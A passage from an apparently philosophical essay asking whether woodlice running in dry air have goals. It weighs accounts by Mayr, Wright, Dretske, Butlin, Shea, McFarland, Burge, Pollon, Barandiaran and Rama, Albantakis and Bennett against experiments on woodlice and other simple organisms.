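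Mayr could answer that natural selection shaped the woodlouse's program according to the value of the endpoint it reached, which is not true of the driver's speed limits. This distinguishes the two cases, but it makes a behaviour's goal hard to distinguish from its function, and we still have to decide which of the behaviour's useful effects is the endpoint.

### The plankton that followed a lamp

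The words "goal" and "function" often seem interchangeable when applied to a behaviour. Okasha notes that "the goal of the bird's dance is to attract mates" and "the function of the bird's dance is to attract mates" mean practically the same thing.

Wright meant his plankton as an exception. They follow light even when it comes from a lamp, but he thought the function of this was to keep their oxygen supply steady. In his view, a function could be either a consequence of reaching the goal or something that normally accompanies reaching it.

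Okasha accepts the first possibility but is less sure about the second. Suppose a behaviour leads to a goal, and reaching the goal brings a benefit. If the benefit helped the animal's ancestors, so did reaching the goal, because that was how they got the benefit. The goal is therefore as good a candidate for the behaviour's function as the benefit is.

Woodlice provide examples of both relationships. The darkness under a stone accompanies the damp but does not cause it. If woodlice avoid light because this got their ancestors to damp places, then by Wright's reasoning the goal is darkness and the function is to reach damp. (Avoiding light may also have hidden them from predators.)

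The response to humidity is different, because its benefits form a chain. Slowing down keeps the animal in humid air, which reduces evaporation, which preserves its body water, which keeps it alive. Natural selection could not have favoured the later effects without favouring the earlier ones that produced them. Okasha says that choosing one effect in such a chain as *the* function is partly a matter of convention, and that the same is probably true of *the* goal.

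### Humid air, low evaporation, enough water or survival

Wright's method was to separate conditions that usually occur together and see which of them the animal follows. Some of the experiments on woodlice do this, at least roughly:

| Possible goal | Evidence for it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Humid air | Woodlice react to small differences in humidity and turn back from drier air | *Porcellio scaber* did not react to differences above 65 per cent humidity, and *Cylisticus convexus* preferred 52 per cent to 100 per cent |
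| Low evaporation | Woodlice cluster more in warmer air at the same humidity, and huddling saves water even where there is no humid place to go | *Cylisticus* moved away from saturated air, where evaporation is slowest |
| Enough water in the body | Drying out strengthens the response to humidity and can reverse the response to light | Woodlice turn back from dry air before they have lost much water |
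| Survival | All these responses can help to keep the animal alive | Almost any useful response would fit |

Having enough water in the body is the goal that best fits this evidence. It would explain why such different responses change as the animal dries out. If a woodlouse can also have too much water, this goal might explain why *Cylisticus* left saturated air, although nobody measured how much water those animals contained.

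The difficulty in the table is not serious, because one condition can trigger an action that is meant to change a different condition. People put on a coat to stay warm, but they do it when they feel cold air at the door, before they have lost much heat.

But the same evidence could also mean that humid air is the woodlouse's goal and dryness only makes it respond more strongly. In the same way, a hungry person may walk faster to a restaurant than someone who has just eaten, even though both are trying to reach it. Under either interpretation, we would expect a dry woodlouse to react more strongly than one with plenty of water, so we can't use this result to decide which is right.

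Survival is the least informative candidate for the goal of running in dry air, because it would also be the goal of eating and of hiding from spiders. It is also not a natural place to end the chain of effects, since natural selection favours survival only because animals that survive can reproduce or help their relatives reproduce.

Someone who goes out to buy bread has a similar chain of ends: reaching the shop, having bread and eating it. This isn't usually puzzling, because the shopper treats some of these ends as means to others. If a neighbour offered them a loaf on the way, they would no longer have a reason to go to the shop. Nothing we know about woodlice shows that they treat humid air as a means to anything. There may therefore be no fact about exactly which end their response has, between humid air and survival. But this doesn't make food or warmth equally good candidates.

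### Is evaporation a marker?

Wright inferred the plankton's goal from what they responded to. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mistakes in action* that goal-directed actions usually start and stop in response to what they call a marker, which is something other than the goal.

Their main example is blood clotting. Platelets, the small cell fragments that help form a clot, have no receptor for injuries as such. They respond to a short, repeated sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein that touches blood when a vessel is damaged. Injuries vary greatly, but this sequence is always the same and easy to detect.

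Markers can also stop an action. The goal of eating is to supply nutrients to the body's tissues, which usually takes several hours. An animal that kept eating until its tissues had enough would eat far too much. In mammals, stomach stretching is one of the signals that stop a meal much earlier.

Hill and colleagues define a marker by four conditions. One thing, x, is a marker for another, y, if:

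1. the organism's behaviour is directed towards y in pursuit of some goal;
2. x is not the same thing as y;
3. x is a feature of y or regularly occurs with it; and
4. the organism could use x to achieve the goal.

Suppose the woodlouse's goal is to keep enough water in its body, and y is a humid place. Slow evaporation can then be the marker, because it is different from a humid place but regularly occurs there, and a woodlouse could use it to decide where to stop. Like a full stomach, it also gives an early signal. A woodlouse that slowed down only after its body had regained the lost water might already have left the humid place. Humidity itself could be the marker instead, since the evidence that woodlice respond to evaporation is suggestive but not conclusive.

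This shows only that evaporation would be a suitable marker if the behaviour were goal-directed. The first condition already assumes that it is, so we can't use the definition to prove that the behaviour is goal-directed. Hill and colleagues would look at whether the behaviour can be correct or mistaken. They don't require a goal-directed animal to "have" a goal in any further sense, such as an intention.

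Their approach can give the opposite answer to Wright's. In experiments they describe, toads approached rectangles that moved in the direction of their longer sides, although there was no food. By Wright's method, a toad's goal would be to reach something that looks like such a rectangle, so the toad would have succeeded. If its goal is food, the rectangle is only a marker and the toad has made a mistake.

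Suppose a similar experiment kept the air humid around a woodlouse's humidity sensors while the rest of its body dried out, and the woodlouse stopped walking. It would have succeeded if its goal was to have humid air at its sensors, but made a mistake if its goal was to keep enough water. The history of the response supports keeping enough water as the goal, because stopping where their bodies were still drying out would not have helped earlier woodlice.

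The rule that actions are always controlled by markers and never by goals is probably too strict. It implies that evidence that woodlice respond to evaporation is evidence that low evaporation is *not* their goal. Yet a thermostat responds to temperature and also seems to control it. One could reply that the thermostat really responds to the bending of a metal strip, which is a marker for temperature. But then a woodlouse's sense organs would provide a marker for evaporation in the same way, and low evaporation could still be the goal.

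### Does a goal have to be learned?

Some philosophers think that evolution is not enough, and that an individual must learn before its behaviour can count as action. Fred Dretske, whose theory Butlin sets out, held that an action is behaviour governed by thought. In his theory, a kind of behaviour counts as action only if:

1. some internal state of the system is correlated with a feature of its environment;
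2. the system learns to produce the behaviour when it is in that state; and
3. it learns this partly because the state is correlated with that feature.

For example, a bird might try pecking at various objects and find that red pellets taste good. Its visual system already enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view. Learning connects that state to pecking because the state correlates with red pellets. Dretske would say the state now represents red pellets and amounts to a simple belief that they are there.

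A woodlouse presumably meets the first condition, since it could not respond at all without some internal state that varies with humidity or evaporation. If the response is unlearned, as seems likely, the woodlouse fails the other two conditions, so Dretske would not count its running in dry air as an action.

In 1991 the philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that it is unclear why learning, rather than evolution or design, must connect the internal state to the behaviour. If we replace "the system learns" with "natural selection favours", woodlice probably meet all three conditions. Some internal state correlates with dry air, and selection connected that state to running partly because of this correlation.

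One reply is that plants and thermostats would then count as agents. Dretske's example was the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin finds this reply unsatisfying, and it would not persuade anyone who already thinks thermostats have goals. He suggests a better defence might appeal to autonomy, meaning some independence from the information that went into making the system. A woodlouse with a fixed response would have little autonomy, because its ancestors' circumstances settled how it reacts to dry air and nothing that happens to it can change that reaction. But Butlin says a full justification would need more than this.

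The work on markers gives some support to Dennett. Hill and colleagues hold that inherited and learned markers play the same part in goal-directed behaviour, and that both can lead to correct or mistaken actions. They see the main difference as whether a marker gets its role over generations or within a lifetime. They also report that the worm *C. elegans*, which is simpler than a woodlouse, is initially attracted to the smell of some harmful bacteria but can learn from experience to avoid it. So even if having a goal strictly requires learning, some simple animals could still qualify.

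Butlin accepts the learning requirement but thinks Dretske's conditions are too weak. His counterexample is a program that learns to label photographs. It meets Dretske's three conditions, but its answer to one photograph does not affect which one it sees next. In contrast, when a program learns to play a video game, each move affects what happens afterwards, and the program learns to make moves that lead to higher scores later. Butlin counts the game player as an agent and the labeller as only a classifier. He requires the learning process to be sensitive to how outputs affect later inputs, and to favour outputs that contribute to success over a whole series of interactions.

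A woodlouse's movements affect what it senses next, since walking takes it into different air. But Butlin doesn't think this is enough to give it a goal if it didn't learn to move this way from where its earlier movements took it. He makes the same point about a robot programmed with an efficient route through a maze. Each turn helps the robot get out, but the robot hasn't learned to make those turns.

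Natural selection made running in dry air more common among woodlice, but it didn't teach any woodlouse what running leads to. Running in dry air helped earlier woodlice because of the air they reached afterwards, so selection was in a way sensitive to the later effects of running. Butlin also says at one point that goals need a history of "learning or selection of a particular kind", which may seem to include natural selection. But when he compares the two processes, he says that learning changes an individual system, whereas natural selection changes a population.

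Butlin leaves testing his account on animals to later work, and he does not claim that it defines every sense of goal-directed behaviour. A woodlouse could therefore fail his test and still have a goal in Mayr's sense. To pass, it would have to learn to do something like cross a strip of dry ground to reach damp ground on the other side, despite its usual tendency to turn back from dry air.

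## Can an animal have a goal without representing it?

Someone who goes out to buy bread has bread as a goal even if the bakery has closed down. Presumably something in their head makes bread the goal, whether or not there is any to buy. If woodlice had an inner state that stood for humid air, and this state helped to make them run, Allee's animals could have been looking for humid air in a dish that had none. Knowing what the state stood for would also tell us whether they were after humid air, darkness or each other's company.

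The main reason to think that having a goal requires representing it is that behaviour and evolutionary history do not fully settle either question. Okasha considers an inner representation of the goal the most promising candidate for what goal-directed processes have in common. This would also explain why deliberate human action counts as goal-directed, since a conscious plan is one kind of representation.

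Okasha is less sure how far the idea extends. If a tadpole has the goal of becoming a frog, something in the tadpole has to stand for a frog, presumably its genes. The claim that genes represent adult bodies is more controversial than the claim that brain states represent things. In 1976 the philosopher Andrew Woodfield proposed a looser requirement. He thought the core cases of having a goal involve wanting something, and other processes count as having a goal if an inner state sufficiently like wanting produces them. Nagel objected that nothing in a tadpole's genes resembles a desire. A woodlouse's dryness is a little more like a desire, because it makes the animal restless, as thirst can do to a person. But a thirsty person usually also has some idea of what would help.

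### Comparing the air with a target

A comparator is a simple device with something like a represented goal. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* explains how one works in a car's cruise control:

1. A speedometer turns the rotation of the wheels into an electrical signal.
2. Another signal represents the speed that the driver has chosen. This target is the *set point*.
3. The comparator subtracts the actual speed from the chosen speed to get an error signal.
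4. The error signal controls the engine. If the driver has chosen 100 km/h and the car is doing 94, the engine works harder, and the error shrinks as the car speeds up.

A woodlouse can easily be described in the same way, perhaps too easily. Suppose its speed in millimetres per second is one tenth of the difference between 100 and the relative humidity, so that at 40 per cent humidity it walks at 6 mm/s. This looks like a comparator with a set point of 100 per cent. But the rule "start from 10 and subtract 0.1 for every percentage point of humidity" gives the same speeds and mentions no target. The speed at which syrup pours also depends on its temperature, and nobody thinks that syrup compares its temperature with a target.

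The cruise control has a separate signal for its target speed. The driver can change that signal by pressing a button, without changing how the speedometer or engine works, and the car then settles at a different speed. A woodlouse would have a set point in this sense if changing some state inside it could make it settle at a different humidity while its sense organs and legs worked as before. Gunn, Waloff and Wilson did not design their experiments to find such a state.

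The best case for a set point is Wilson's *Cylisticus*, which was more restless in air either drier or wetter than a middling humidity, much as a cruise control reacts when the car is either too slow or too fast. But two opposed responses could produce the same pattern without a target. Suppose one response adds 8 mm/s to the animal's speed in completely dry air, 2 mm/s in half-saturated air and nothing in saturated air, and another does the reverse. The animal will walk at 8 mm/s in completely dry or saturated air and at 4 mm/s in half-saturated air. It will therefore spend most time in half-saturated air, although nothing inside it corresponds to "50 per cent".

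A woodlouse reacts more strongly to humidity when it has dried out. This could just be because the same signal has a larger effect, rather than because the animal has a new target.

### Sensing dry air and aiming at humid air

A woodlouse without a set point might still represent something. Nicholas Shea, whose account of functions Butlin follows, set out a theory of representation in his 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science*. Roughly, a system's inner states represent things if:

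- the system reliably brings about some outcome, from a range of inputs and in a range of conditions, and its history helps to explain why it does so;
- its inner states have a useful relation to the world, such as a correlation with some feature of it; and
- the system brings about the outcome by using those states, and this works because of that relation.

Some state in a woodlouse correlates with dry air or with evaporation, and natural selection probably favoured the animal's response to it. It is debatable whether a signal that only changes the animal's speed counts as a representation, because the animal can do so little with it. The dryness of the woodlouse's body is a better candidate, because it affects the responses to both humidity and light.

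Even if these states are representations, they may be the wrong kind to represent a goal. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe compared a man's shopping list with the list that a detective makes while following him round the shop. The two lists may contain the same words, but if the detective's list doesn't match what is in the basket, the mistake is in the list, whereas if the shopper's list doesn't match, the mistake is in what he bought. Shea calls representations like the detective's list descriptive and those like the shopper's directive.

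A signal that correlates with dry air is at most like the detective's list. It can be wrong, for example if an experimenter dries only the air around the animal's sense organs. But a represented goal has to be like the shopping list, in that it stands for a condition that the animal's behaviour is supposed to bring about. A car's fuel light comes on when the tank is nearly empty, and the driver may then look for a filling station, but the light doesn't stand for a filling station.

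Ruth Millikan, another philosopher, has argued that simple signals often indicate a fact and give an instruction at the same time. A fire alarm, for instance, means both that there is a fire and that people should leave. So the woodlouse's signal might indicate dry air and also give an instruction. But the instruction seems to be "move faster" rather than "get to humid air", because the signal changes only the animal's speed and has the same effect wherever the humid air is.

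If we appeal to natural selection to say that the instruction is to get to humid air, as Mayr could for his program, then calling humid air a represented goal adds nothing to saying that the response has a function.

Behaviour much more elaborate than that of woodlice can also require less representation than it seems to. Okasha describes the hunting spider *Portia*, which makes long detours around obstacles to reach its prey, even when this means losing sight of it. Experiments have shown that the spider chooses its direction by a rule of thumb, based on whether there are horizontal lines in its view, although it appears to scan the ground and plan a route before setting off. So we can't infer that an animal represents its route just because the route is a good one, though the spider may still represent its prey.

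### McFarland's three kinds of system

David McFarland, who studied animal behaviour, drew some useful distinctions in his book *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs*. As *Guilty Robots* (2009), a short notice of the book, reports them:

- A *goal-achieving* system can change its behaviour, for example by stopping, when it has achieved a goal.
- A *goal-seeking* system is designed to work towards a goal that nothing in the system represents.
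- A *goal-directed* system has a representation of the goal, which informs its behaviour.

A woodlouse that stops in humid air is goal-achieving, but it is less clear that it is goal-seeking. If natural selection can count as design, turning back from drier air and steering away from light both fit the definition of goal-seeking well. Running about in the dry half of a chamber fits less well, because the runs can take the animal either toward humid air or away from it. Nothing we know about woodlice requires us to call them goal-directed in McFarland's sense.

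The names are a little misleading because all three contain the word "goal". An electric kettle that switches itself off when the water boils is a goal-achieving system, but few people would say that boiling water is literally the kettle's goal. Reaching a humid place could likewise be only an outcome for the woodlouse, not a goal.

McFarland also discussed *stigmergy*, in which behaviour results directly from the effects of earlier behaviour on the local environment. The huddles that woodlice form in dry air are a good example. Each animal that settles makes others more likely to settle there, so the huddle can grow without any of the animals representing a huddle.

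McFarland was much more sceptical about goals than these distinctions suggest. *Goals, No-Goals and Own Goals* (Montefiore and Noble, 1989) presents his view as an extreme position in a debate between three scientists and three philosophers. He questioned whether the scientific study of animal behaviour needs the idea of goal-directedness. According to Okasha, he held that even human behaviour isn't really goal-directed, and that natural selection has given us the delusion that it is. He seems to have thought this because he didn't believe in mental representations.

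If having a goal requires a representation, and there are no representations, then nobody has ever gone out with the goal of buying bread. It would be strange to accept that conclusion because of a definition. Most people who are sure they have gone out for bread will either reject McFarland's doubts about representation or drop the requirement that goals be represented.

### Acting without representing

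The philosopher Tyler Burge argued in 2009 that animals can act without representing anything. He used the term "primitive agency" for behaviour by the whole organism that comes from its own central behavioural capacities, and he thought even the swimming of a paramecium, a single-celled organism, could qualify.

The idea is somewhat intuitive. Running is something a woodlouse does, whereas losing water or being rolled over by the wind is something that happens to it. When it runs, the animal coordinates its fourteen legs and supplies the energy, and the result is good or bad for it as a whole. All of this could be true even if its speed depended only on the current humidity of the air. The account also excludes a marble settling in a bowl, because a marble has no capacities for behaviour and no needs.

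But acting is different from having a goal. People who pace while on the phone are acting, though they have no destination. So Burge gives us a good reason to say that a running woodlouse is acting, and a weaker one to say that it is trying to reach humid air.

Pollon (2019), in *Agency in the Natural World*, objects that Burge's account is empty because no observation could refute it. The difficulty is that it's unclear what makes a capacity "central". Pollon considers whether the word could mean control by a cell's nucleus, or by a central nervous system, which a paramecium doesn't have. Woodlice do have a central nervous system, so the problem is less severe for them. But if dry air made a woodlouse run partly by acting directly on its muscles, it would still be unclear how much of the running came from anything central.

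Pollon agrees with Burge that a definition of basic agency should not mention representations. We don't yet know which organisms have them, or how simple an agent can be. Pollon proposes instead that the simplest agents move towards the best available place overall, given several often conflicting features of their surroundings that matter to their biological needs. Pollon calls this "utopic behaviour" and cites simple organisms as evidence, such as the water flea *Daphnia* and the single-celled alga *Chlamydomonas*.

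A response to humidity alone would not qualify, because the animal would have nothing to weigh against humidity. But light, humidity, contact with surfaces and the presence of other woodlice all affect where real woodlice settle, and an *Oniscus* that moves towards light after drying out is in effect giving up darkness for a chance of finding somewhere damp. A marble acted on by several physical forces would also settle at a compromise between them, but that compromise would not serve any need of the marble's.

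If Pollon is right, woodlice may have the best place overall as their goal, and humidity would be only one of the things that make a place good. A very damp place that was bright, bare and empty of other woodlice could be worse for them than a fairly damp one under a stone, so "humid places" would describe their goal badly.

### Keeping oneself alive

Another group of theories starts from the fact that living things have to keep themselves going. A stone continues to exist if we leave it alone, but a woodlouse has to keep taking in energy, repairing itself and replacing water. In an influential paper of 2009, Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde set three conditions for being an agent:

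- Individuality: the system's own processes keep it distinct from its surroundings.
- Asymmetry: the system is an active source of its interaction with the environment, and doesn't merely undergo it.
- Normativity: it regulates this interaction according to a standard that comes from what it needs to keep going.

Woodlice meet the condition of individuality, and when they start to run they plausibly meet the condition of asymmetry. Whether they meet the last condition depends on what counts as regulation. A simple speed rule affects how much water an animal loses, but it works the same way however dehydrated the animal is. A response that gets stronger as the body dries out is a clearer case of regulation, because it depends on the body water that the animal has to maintain. So these theories give more support for attributing a goal to the woodlice that experimenters have observed than to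 an idealised woodlouse that reacts only to the air.

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, group the 2009 account with those that link agency to the ability to stay in or return to a preferred state. They argue that this ability is too common to be sufficient for agency, since a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable behaviour. This is a good objection to any theory that counts whatever sustains itself as an agent. It is less convincing against the 2009 account, which also requires regulation. A candle flame sustains itself by melting wax and drawing in air, but when the wax runs low it doesn't change what it does in a way that would keep it burning.

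López-Díaz and Gershenson also separate having goals from being an agent. For them, a system is goal-directed if its activity tends to keep it viable, and it is an agent only if its own organisation also lets it adjust its behaviour in anticipation of possible futures. By their definitions, a woodlouse could have a goal without being an agent. Butlin, by contrast, thinks only agents have goals. Some of this disagreement is about the word "agent" and doesn't affect how anyone expects woodlice to behave.

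A deeper problem is that self-maintenance most directly gives an animal the goal of staying alive. The need to survive does not single out humid air as a goal in the way a representation of humid air would. This seems to be the main drawback of giving up the representation requirement. Theories that appeal to an animal's needs can fairly easily avoid giving the marble a goal, but they have more trouble saying exactly what the animal's goal is.

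Barandiaran and Rama try to fill this gap in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*. They describe a hierarchy in which narrower goals serve broader ones, and the broadest is to maintain the whole organisation of the animal's behaviour. Their example is a guest at a party who wants ginger ale in a favourite glass. Finding none in the fridge or the pantry, the guest tries a shop and then a café, and afterwards goes back to look for the glass. If every attempt failed, the guest could give up on ginger ale and still enjoy the party.

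On one view, goals are attractors, but only temporary ones. If every state that an animal tended towards were a goal, the animal could never fail, because wherever it ended up would be its goal. The main goal of every living thing would also be to die. In addition, a goal normally stops attracting us once we have reached it, as the fridge does once we have had a drink.

Barandiaran and Rama list the requirements that behaviour must meet, from beginning to end, to be directed at a goal. The table applies the main ones to real woodlice and to an imaginary animal that has only the simple speed rule.

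| Requirement | Animal with only the speed rule | Real woodlice |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour starts in relation to the goal | It runs when the air is dry | They do the same, more strongly when they are dry themselves |
| It compensates for disturbances | It runs again if someone puts it back in dry air, but never corrects its heading | They also turn back on entering drier air |
| It can switch to another method | No | *Oniscus* may move towards light after drying out |
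| Success leads on to other behaviour | It slows down or stops | They rest, and go out to forage at night |
| Failure has consequences beyond blind repetition | It keeps running | *Cylisticus* bunches together on dry paper, but runs until it dies when the air is very dry too |

The requirement about how behaviour starts excludes outcomes that an animal comes across by chance while doing something else. If you find a 50-euro note while walking down the street, your walk wasn't directed at finding it, though bending down to pick it up is directed at getting it. Similarly, if a woodlouse happens to stop on damp ground while foraging, its foraging wasn't directed at reaching damp ground. There is a better case that a woodlouse has humid places as a goal if it started to run because its shelter had dried out.

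The speed rule clearly fails these requirements, and real woodlice meet several of them to some extent. However, Barandiaran and Rama also expect goals to belong to a web of habits that support each other and grow stronger with use. They compare an isolated habit to a parasite. Woodlice have several responses that work together, but if these are inborn and mostly fixed, they aren't habits of this kind. On a strict reading of the theory, woodlice therefore probably don't have goals, although the theory doesn't require them to represent humid air.

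Barandiaran and Rama test their theory on a mistake babies make. An experimenter repeatedly hides a toy in place A, and a baby of 8 to 12 months finds it there each time. The experimenter then hides the toy in place B, in full view. After a few seconds' delay, the baby often reaches for A again. If the experimenter first moves the baby to the other side of the table, which swaps left and right, the baby succeeds at B by reaching to the same side as before. Babies also do better at B if they search standing up instead of sitting.

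So the baby's posture and its habit of reaching one way help determine where it reaches, and it may reach for the wrong place without a mistaken belief about where the toy is. Few people would conclude that the baby isn't trying to get the toy. This is a good example of a goal that doesn't depend on a map, but it is weaker evidence that an animal can have a goal with no representation at all, because the baby may still represent the toy.

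### Does a bacterium have a goal?

Many people who reject the representation requirement think that bacteria have goals. Mayr's example was a bacterium that swims towards more oxygen. If something with no nervous system can have a goal, it may seem obvious that a woodlouse can too.

The case for *E. coli* is fairly strong, because how long it swims before tumbling depends on whether conditions are improving. A bacterium can also be wrong about this. In 1972 Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland suddenly raised the concentration of an attractive chemical around *Salmonella* bacteria, which steer in much the same way. The cells swam smoothly for a while, as they do when heading somewhere better, although the new concentration was the same in every direction. Some people would take this as evidence that the bacteria have a simple representation of things getting better.

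If the reading that *E. coli* stores is a representation, it records how things are, as the detective's list does. The cell compares two readings but has no target concentration, and it keeps swimming even at the top of the gradient. This fits awkwardly with Mayr's own definition, because he said that a goal-directed process stops when it reaches its endpoint. A woodlouse that comes to rest in humid air fits that part of the definition better.

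A woodlouse that only changes its speed is in some ways a worse candidate for having a goal than a bacterium, because it doesn't respond to progress. It runs equally fast whether it is about to reach humid air or has just left it. We therefore can't argue that woodlice must have goals because bacteria do and woodlice are more complex, if the woodlouse's response is simpler than the bacterium's. The argument does apply when woodlice turn back from drier air, at least if they do it by comparing the air now with the air a moment ago.

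Theories based on self-maintenance give a more qualified answer about bacteria. The microbiologist Julius Adler showed in 1969 that *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals that it can't use as food, so its steering evidently doesn't depend on whether the cell benefits from the chemical. A woodlouse would be similar if its speed depended on the humidity of the air and not on how dry its own body was. Both responses usually help keep the organism alive, but neither depends on whether it is helping at the time.

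### Two networks that do the same job

If two animals behaved alike, could one of them have a goal and the other not? *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) describes simulated organisms, called animats, that come close to this situation. Blocks fall one at a time through a small grid, drifting left or right, and an animat must move sideways to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. Its brain has at most two sensors, two motors and four elements in between, each either on or off.

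The experiment started with 50 separate populations of animats whose brains had no connections. Over 60,000 generations, random mutations changed the brains, and the animats that handled more blocks correctly left more offspring. Animats with a perfect score evolved in 13 of the 50 populations. In six of the 13, the brain contained loops, so that some elements affected each other. In the other seven, signals went only from the sensors towards the motors.

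An observer could say that all of these animats "try" to catch small blocks. Albantakis asks whether anything in them corresponds to this description. One measure of representation is

R = H(E : M | S),

which is the information that an animat's inner states M share with its environment E, beyond what the present state of its sensors S already provides. A simple camera scores zero, however sharp its pictures are, because it only copies what reaches its sensor. Larger animats, with ten elements between sensors and motors, reached only about 0.6 bits in a similar task, which is less than the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question.

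A memoryless humidity response also scores zero by this measure, because the woodlouse's inner state depends only on what it senses now. A woodlouse that retains a trace of how humid the air was a moment ago can score more than zero, since the trace and the present reading together show whether the air is getting more humid as it walks. This is another reason to take turning back more seriously than running. But Albantakis warns that such measures only find correlations that an observer has chosen to look for, and don't show that the animal uses the information.

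Albantakis therefore prefers to ask whether a brain's parts all affect and depend on each other. Integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi developed as a theory of consciousness, measures this with a quantity called Φ. In a brain where signals only go forwards, Φ is zero, because some part is always unaffected by the rest. Albantakis compares such a brain to a cascade of switches, and says that any border we draw around it is arbitrary. Two elements that affect each other can have a Φ above zero, in which case they form a unit with some independence from its surroundings. Albantakis argues that only such a unit could have goals that mean something to the system itself.

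The evolved brains achieved the same success with very different wiring, so we can't tell from a perfect score which kind of brain produced it. They don't quite show that different wiring can produce identical behaviour, because the 13 strains used various strategies. The claim that loops matter for having a goal comes from the theory, not the experiment. Someone who thinks that selection gives behaviour its goals could say that both kinds of animat have the goal of catching small blocks, since both evolved by catching them.

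Loops are also not enough to give a system goals of its own, as Albantakis accepts. Two switches that affect each other are still far from wanting anything, and Albantakis thinks a system would need an enormous number of mechanisms to have goals. Loops do seem to become more useful in harder tasks. When the animats had to catch blocks of sizes 3 and 6 and avoid sizes 4 and 5, which takes more memory, they evolved more integrated brains.

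If humidity simply sets an animal's walking speed, that response needs no loops, so on Albantakis's view it gives the animal no goal. A woodlouse's nervous system almost certainly contains many loops, but the path from its humidity sensors to its legs might hardly involve them. In that case, the woodlouse could be a unified whole in Albantakis's sense, and even have some goals, while its running in dry air was only a reflex.

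## When does a goal explain more than the movement rule does?

Suppose physiologists could explain every step a woodlouse takes by its sense organs, nerves and muscles. Anyone who still said the woodlouse was trying to reach a humid place would need a reason to add a goal to an explanation that already seemed complete.

In *Folk-Psychological Explanations* (1991), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett grants that chemical explanations go deeper than explanations by goals and can be more precise, but he argues that a goal can bring together behaviours that chemistry would not. This defence would hold even if we knew all the chemistry, so it doesn't treat goals as a stopgap. An animal may get food by running, digging, swimming or keeping still, in response to many different sights, smells and sounds. There may be nothing that its nerves do on all these occasions and on no others, but each time the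 animal did something likely to get it food. Someone who has noticed this can predict that it will go after a rabbit "somehow".

Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, compares two people watching an animal threatened by a predator, each of whom can predict something the other can't. One knows only that the animal wants to escape, and can predict that it will do something to improve its chances, but not whether it will climb, swim or lie still. The other is a physiologist with very good but imperfect knowledge of the animal's brain. The physiologist can predict that the animal will go towards a tree and make climbing movements, but not that it will hold on tightly enough to get away.

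### The thermostat

Bennett therefore proposes what he calls the *unity condition*. An animal has a goal only if a single account in terms of that goal covers a class of its behaviour that no single mechanical generalisation covers. A mechanical generalisation links one kind of stimulus to one kind of movement. It can include a few adjustable settings, so "the drier the air, the faster it walks" is one generalisation, even though it covers many speeds.

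A thermostat fails this test. Its switch closes when its temperature falls to 66 degrees Fahrenheit and opens when its temperature rises to 70. This rule covers exactly the same behaviour as saying that the thermostat does what it can to keep the room close to 68 degrees, but without mentioning 68 degrees or any other goal. Bennett concludes that saying the thermostat has a goal is false, not merely unnecessary.

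Bennett thinks we already reason like this about animals. A chameleon that flicks out its tongue and catches a fly seems to want the fly. But he expects that if we learned that one fairly simple mechanism linked the fly's position to the tongue's movement, we would say, "Oh, so that's all it was!"

Donald Davidson took this to mean that an animal could lose its goals when a scientist discovered the mechanism. Bennett replied that the test depends on whether there is a single mechanism, not whether anyone knows about it. Christopher Peacocke objected that an animal with only one way of catching flies could still be trying to catch them. Bennett denied this for cases where one kind of stimulus always triggers that movement. If many different cues trigger it, he thought the animal passed the test, because nothing mechanical unites the cues.

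Peacocke's objection is more persuasive when applied to people. A patient who can do nothing except press a button when in pain still wants the nurse to come. Bennett could answer that we know a lot more about the patient than that. In a later paper he accepts that when the rest of an animal's behaviour is complex, it can be reasonable to see a simple response as directed at a goal. So even if a woodlouse runs in dry air for a simple reason, the rest of its behaviour is relevant to whether it has humid places as a goal.

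### One rule for speed

Bennett has a similar rule for attributing beliefs. We should explain behaviour by a belief only if the situations in which the behaviour occurs share a feature that involves the content of that belief, and share no simpler feature. Suppose an animal waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a trace of a certain chemical in the water. We have no reason to think it believes that this will bring it food, because the chemical already distinguishes all the situations in which it does this.

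A woodlouse that only changes its speed is in the same position. It walks fast whenever the air is dry, and we can identify those situations without mentioning anywhere it could go or crediting it with the belief that walking will take it somewhere more humid. "It moves less when the air is humid" describes the whole response, so a goal adds nothing to the explanation. Adding longer rests and more frequent turns makes little difference, because humidity affects these too and we can treat them as parts of the same response.

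The unity condition also gives sensible results in two cases that were problems for definitions based on plasticity and persistence. The village is not the driver's goal, because one rule about speed limits covers how the driver behaves on the ring road. The bottom of the bowl is not the marble's goal, because one law of motion covers how the marble moves.

### Five ways to lose less water

Woodlice do more than change their speed, and several of their responses reduce water loss:

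| Response | Trigger | Leads to humid places? | Reduces water loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing down and resting | Humid air | Yes | Yes |
| Turning back | Crossing into drier air | Yes | Yes |
| Steering away from light | More light on one eye than on the other | Often, in nature | Often, in nature |
| Steering towards light | Light, when an *Oniscus* has dried out | If it finds a new damp shelter | If it finds a new damp shelter |
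| Settling in a cluster | Contact with other woodlice | No | Yes |

We can use Bennett's rule to choose between two possible goals for woodlice, getting to humid places and losing less water. Bennett considers a monkey that gives a warning call, which may be meant to make other monkeys climb trees or to make them believe that a leopard is near. If the monkey only ever calls when this would get the others to climb, we should attribute the simpler aim of making them climb. To attribute the aim of changing their beliefs, we would need cases in which the others could use the information about the leopard in some other way. Clustering provides similar evidence for woodlice, because it saves water without taking them to a humid place. The goal of losing less water can therefore explain clustering, while the goal of getting to humid places can't.

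Five responses may not be enough to justify attributing a goal. Bennett (1983), in *Cognitive ethology*, suggests that a mechanical explanation may be better even when it takes "two or three" mechanical generalisations to cover what a single goal explains. He later describes the condition as a matter of degree. It rules out a goal when there is one mechanism, clearly allows a goal when there are thousands, and makes attributing a goal "permissible but not very good" in many cases in between. Five mechanisms would put woodlice just above the bottom of this range.

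We could also count fewer than five generalisations. Bennett notes that an animal's state, such as its level of blood sugar, switches many of its responses on and off, but he leaves these switches out for simplicity. If we treat dryness as a switch, steering away from light and steering towards it could be one response with two settings. Turning back might also be part of the response to humidity, if that response lags behind changes in the air. We would then have three generalisations, about humidity, light and touch, and the mechanism might explain more than the goal does.

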